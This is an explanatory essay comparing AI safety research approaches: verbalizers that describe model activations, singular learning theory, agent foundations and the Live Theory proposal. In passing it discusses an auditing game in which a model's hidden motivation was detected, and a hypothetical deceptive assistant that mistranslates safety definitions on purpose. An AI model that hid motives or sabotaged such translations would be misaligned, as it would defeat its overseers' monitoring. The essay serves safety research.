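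These descriptions are not mechanistic explanations by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. They are about the model, and some are falsifiable, as the rhyme experiment shows. But "the model plans to say rabbit" doesn't give the steps that produced the plan or the steps by which the plan affects the answer. The verbalizer is also an unexplained network. Yogesh points out in a personal blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular description.

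Similarly, a judge doesn't know how a courtroom interpreter's brain turns Russian into English, but the court can ask a second interpreter to check the translation. The reconstructor is a much weaker check because it was trained alongside the verbalizer. On average, deleting true claims from the descriptions reduced the score more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

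Related tools called activation oracles answer questions instead of writing open-ended descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. They also found that the question could lead an oracle to make something up confidently, whereas a verbalizer is given no question that could prompt this.

Verbalizers depend less than circuit analysis does on a model's structure staying fixed. Researchers can train one for a new model without finding any circuits, as long as the model produces activations and a copy of it can generate text. But the choice of layer still matters. In the auditing game, a verbalizer trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the hidden motivation, while others trained on layers two-thirds of the way through did not. Applying a verbalizer to every token is also impractical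 because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

### Explaining structure through training

Developmental interpretability studies how a network's structure forms during training, so it expects that structure to change. Much of this research draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour, so the best settings often form extended regions. The theory describes how large these regions are. If *V*(ε) is the volume of settings whose error is within ε of the best, then, leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

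*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient. For example, if a network has one weight and its error is *w*², the error stays below 0.0001 as long as *w* is within 0.01 of zero, and λ is ½. If the error is *w*⁴, *w* can be up to 0.1 from zero, and λ is ¼. A smaller λ therefore means that more settings are nearly as good as the best.

With *n* training examples, a learner that follows Bayesian statistics prefers the region with the lowest value of

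*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the average error per example. Suppose that a simple solution has λ = 10 and a more accurate one has λ = 30 but an error that is lower by 0.02. The learner prefers the simple solution until 0.02*n* exceeds 20 log *n*, which happens at about 9,100 examples, and then it switches. Researchers hope that such transitions will reveal when a network forms a new mechanism. But developers train networks by small adjustments to the weights rather than by Bayesian inference, so it takes experiments to find out whether the theory describes a particular network.

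This approach could help with the Pythia heads that changed roles during training, because a team could recheck its monitors whenever it detected a transition. It replaces the assumption of fixity of structure with one about learning, and a system that learnt or modified itself in a very different way might not fit the theory. Reliability of extrapolation also remains a problem, since a team could detect a change without knowing whether it was dangerous. In *MoSSAIC*, an early grant request, Farr planned to study developmental interpretability. He and his co-authors now place singular learning theory between research tied to one kind of system and research meant to apply to all kinds.

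### Agent foundations

Agent foundations claims, for example, that an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will lose money if it pays a little for each trade it likes, and will end up with what it started with. The claim applies whether the agent runs on a transformer or a brain. Much of the field's early work, particularly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumed that capable systems would remove such flaws in themselves and come to resemble ideal agents. The approach doesn't rely on a system's structure staying fixed, but it does depend on this assumption.

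*Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)* describes the paradigm as having too much context and agent foundations as having too little. It illustrates the second problem with two sorting algorithms, quicksort and mergesort. In theory, both take time proportional to *n* log *n* to sort *n* items. But a processor can read data about 300 times faster from its small, nearby cache than from main memory, and Farr and his co-authors say quicksort runs faster because it makes better use of the cache. The theory leaves out this difference because it ignores the hardware.

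The example also gives general theory some support. Quicksort takes *n* log *n* steps only on average, and in the worst case a simple version takes time proportional to *n*². For a million items, that is about 50,000 times as many steps, far more than the cache could make up for. Mergesort never takes more than *n* log *n*, whatever the list. The theory can't predict which program will be faster on a particular laptop, but it can guarantee a limit on the worst case, and people want such guarantees when they ask whether a system is safe. The difficulty for agent foundations is finding equally firm results about systems that are much harder to define than a sorting program. Farr and his co-authors acknowledge that their case against agent foundations is less developed than their case against the paradigm.

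### Live Theory

Farr and his co-authors want methods that take account of a system's details without being tied to one system. They propose Live Theory, an idea that began with Sahil K. Groundless explains it by comparing two ways of inviting people to a conference. An organiser can write a template that begins "Dear {FirstName}" and let software fill in the names. Or she can tell a language model what she wants to say and what she knows about each guest, and let it write each invitation. These invitations might include details the template has no fields for, such as the step-free entrance for one guest and an old colleague's attendance for another.

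On this view, most theories are templates, because they contain variables and people apply them by filling in the values. Live Theory would replace them with "theory-prompts", which describe an insight in a mix of formal and informal language. To use the insight, someone would add an "application-prompt" about their own system, and an AI would write a formal theory to suit that system.

Sahil and his colleagues think this would help with concepts such as deception, which people recognise in particular cases but struggle to define in general. An AI system might define deception as a pattern of activations in one model and as a pattern of messages in a group of models. Both definitions would express the same insight without having to follow from a single formula.

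The closest existing example that Farr and his co-authors offer comes from economics. Guido Lorenzoni and Iván Werning trace inflation to conflict over relative prices and develop this idea in several formal models. Their work shows that an idea can have several useful formalisations. But the economists wrote and compared the models themselves, so it doesn't show that an AI system could do this reliably.

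Live Theory also assumes a period in which AI is cheap, fast and only moderately capable. In *Taking Intelligence Seriously*, Sahil compares the present to the age of the telegraph, when people could see the value of fast messages but few imagined children attending school by video. He and his colleagues expect every researcher to have an AI assistant that can turn an informal suggestion into valid mathematics, including proofs and new definitions, almost instantly. Like a graduate student, the assistant would still need someone to tell it which questions matter.

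Proponents distinguish this from handing alignment to AI because people would supply the insights and decide where to apply them. The distinction is not sharp. Sahil says that "research methodological IDA" would be a fair summary of the proposal if one ignored the changes in concepts he expects. IDA (iterated distillation and amplification) is the task-splitting technique mentioned earlier. An assistant that chooses how to define deception for a new system also makes part of the safety judgement.

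### Putting Live Theory to the test

Suppose an AI assistant translates a finding about deception from transformers to Mamba and proves a theorem about its new definition of deception. Proof-checking software could confirm the theorem, but not that the definition still captures deception. If the definition covers only false statements, a model that misleads people by leaving things out would not count as deceptive. Someone who understands both deception and Mamba would have to check the definition, which is the kind of skilled work Live Theory is supposed to save. A deceptive assistant could also mistranslate on purpose. Natural language autoencoders at least have a reconstruction score, but Live Theory has no comparable measure.

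The proposal includes no criterion for failure, but it does include a prediction that work that now takes many hours of specialist labour will become as quick as changing a variable. To test this, researchers could give one assistant a theory-prompt based on a finding about transformers and ask for a version that works on Mamba. They could give a second assistant the same task with only the original papers, then compare how well the two versions predict the effects of new interventions. They would also have to count the hours experts spent writing the prompt and correcting the results. If the theory-prompt gave no better predictions and saved no time, it would have added nothing.

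Nobody seems to have published such a test, so Live Theory is still a proposal for a method. Groundless lists the position paper, many recorded conversations and eight interface prototypes among its research outputs, but no theory-prompt that anyone has tested on an AI system.

AI may already be better at mathematics than Live Theory assumes. The Riemann hypothesis is an unsolved problem about the zeros of a particular function. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros behave as the hypothesis predicts, and Anthropic reports that an unreleased research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, which few graduate students could do. But the result doesn't show that such work is cheap or instant, or that Claude could judge which definition of deception a safety team needs. AI could become excellent at proofs before it becomes cheap enough for everyone to use all the time,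 so the period that Live Theory describes may never arrive in quite that form. Live Theory accepts that the period may be short, and argues that preparing for it would still be worthwhile.

If Live Theory worked, it would make fixity of structure unnecessary, because an AI assistant would rewrite the theory whenever the system changed. Safety teams would still need a form of reliability of extrapolation, because they would rely on the assistants to extrapolate by keeping up with the systems they describe and preserving what matters in each translation.

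### How people have responded

Little detailed criticism of the MoSSAIC argument seems to have been published. Farr mentioned "both positive and critical feedback" in his early grant request, but did not say what the critics objected to. That request raised no money and received no comments. His later request on Manifund has two comments, both recommending funding, and one is from Aditya Adiga, a co-author of the expanded paper. Farr also cites the conferences and the course that accepted the work as evidence of its impact. These acceptances suggest that people find the argument worth discussing, but not that its premises are true.

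One reader objected to Live Theory on the grounds that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely sensitive to context but would use that sensitivity for its own goals. Sahil agreed that greater sensitivity could make abuse much worse, and replied that by "sensitivity" he means a caring response to what matters to others. His reply answers the objection by including good values in the definition, so someone still has to work out how to give an AI system those values.

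DeepMind's change of direction is more informative about the original critique, although Nanda and colleagues don't present it as a reply. They agree that complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach, but doubt that the first dangerous systems will be very different from today's. They add that anyone who expects a great difference should be less enthusiastic about almost all empirical safety research, not just theirs. Farr and colleagues would largely agree, since they say much of their threat model applies across AI safety.
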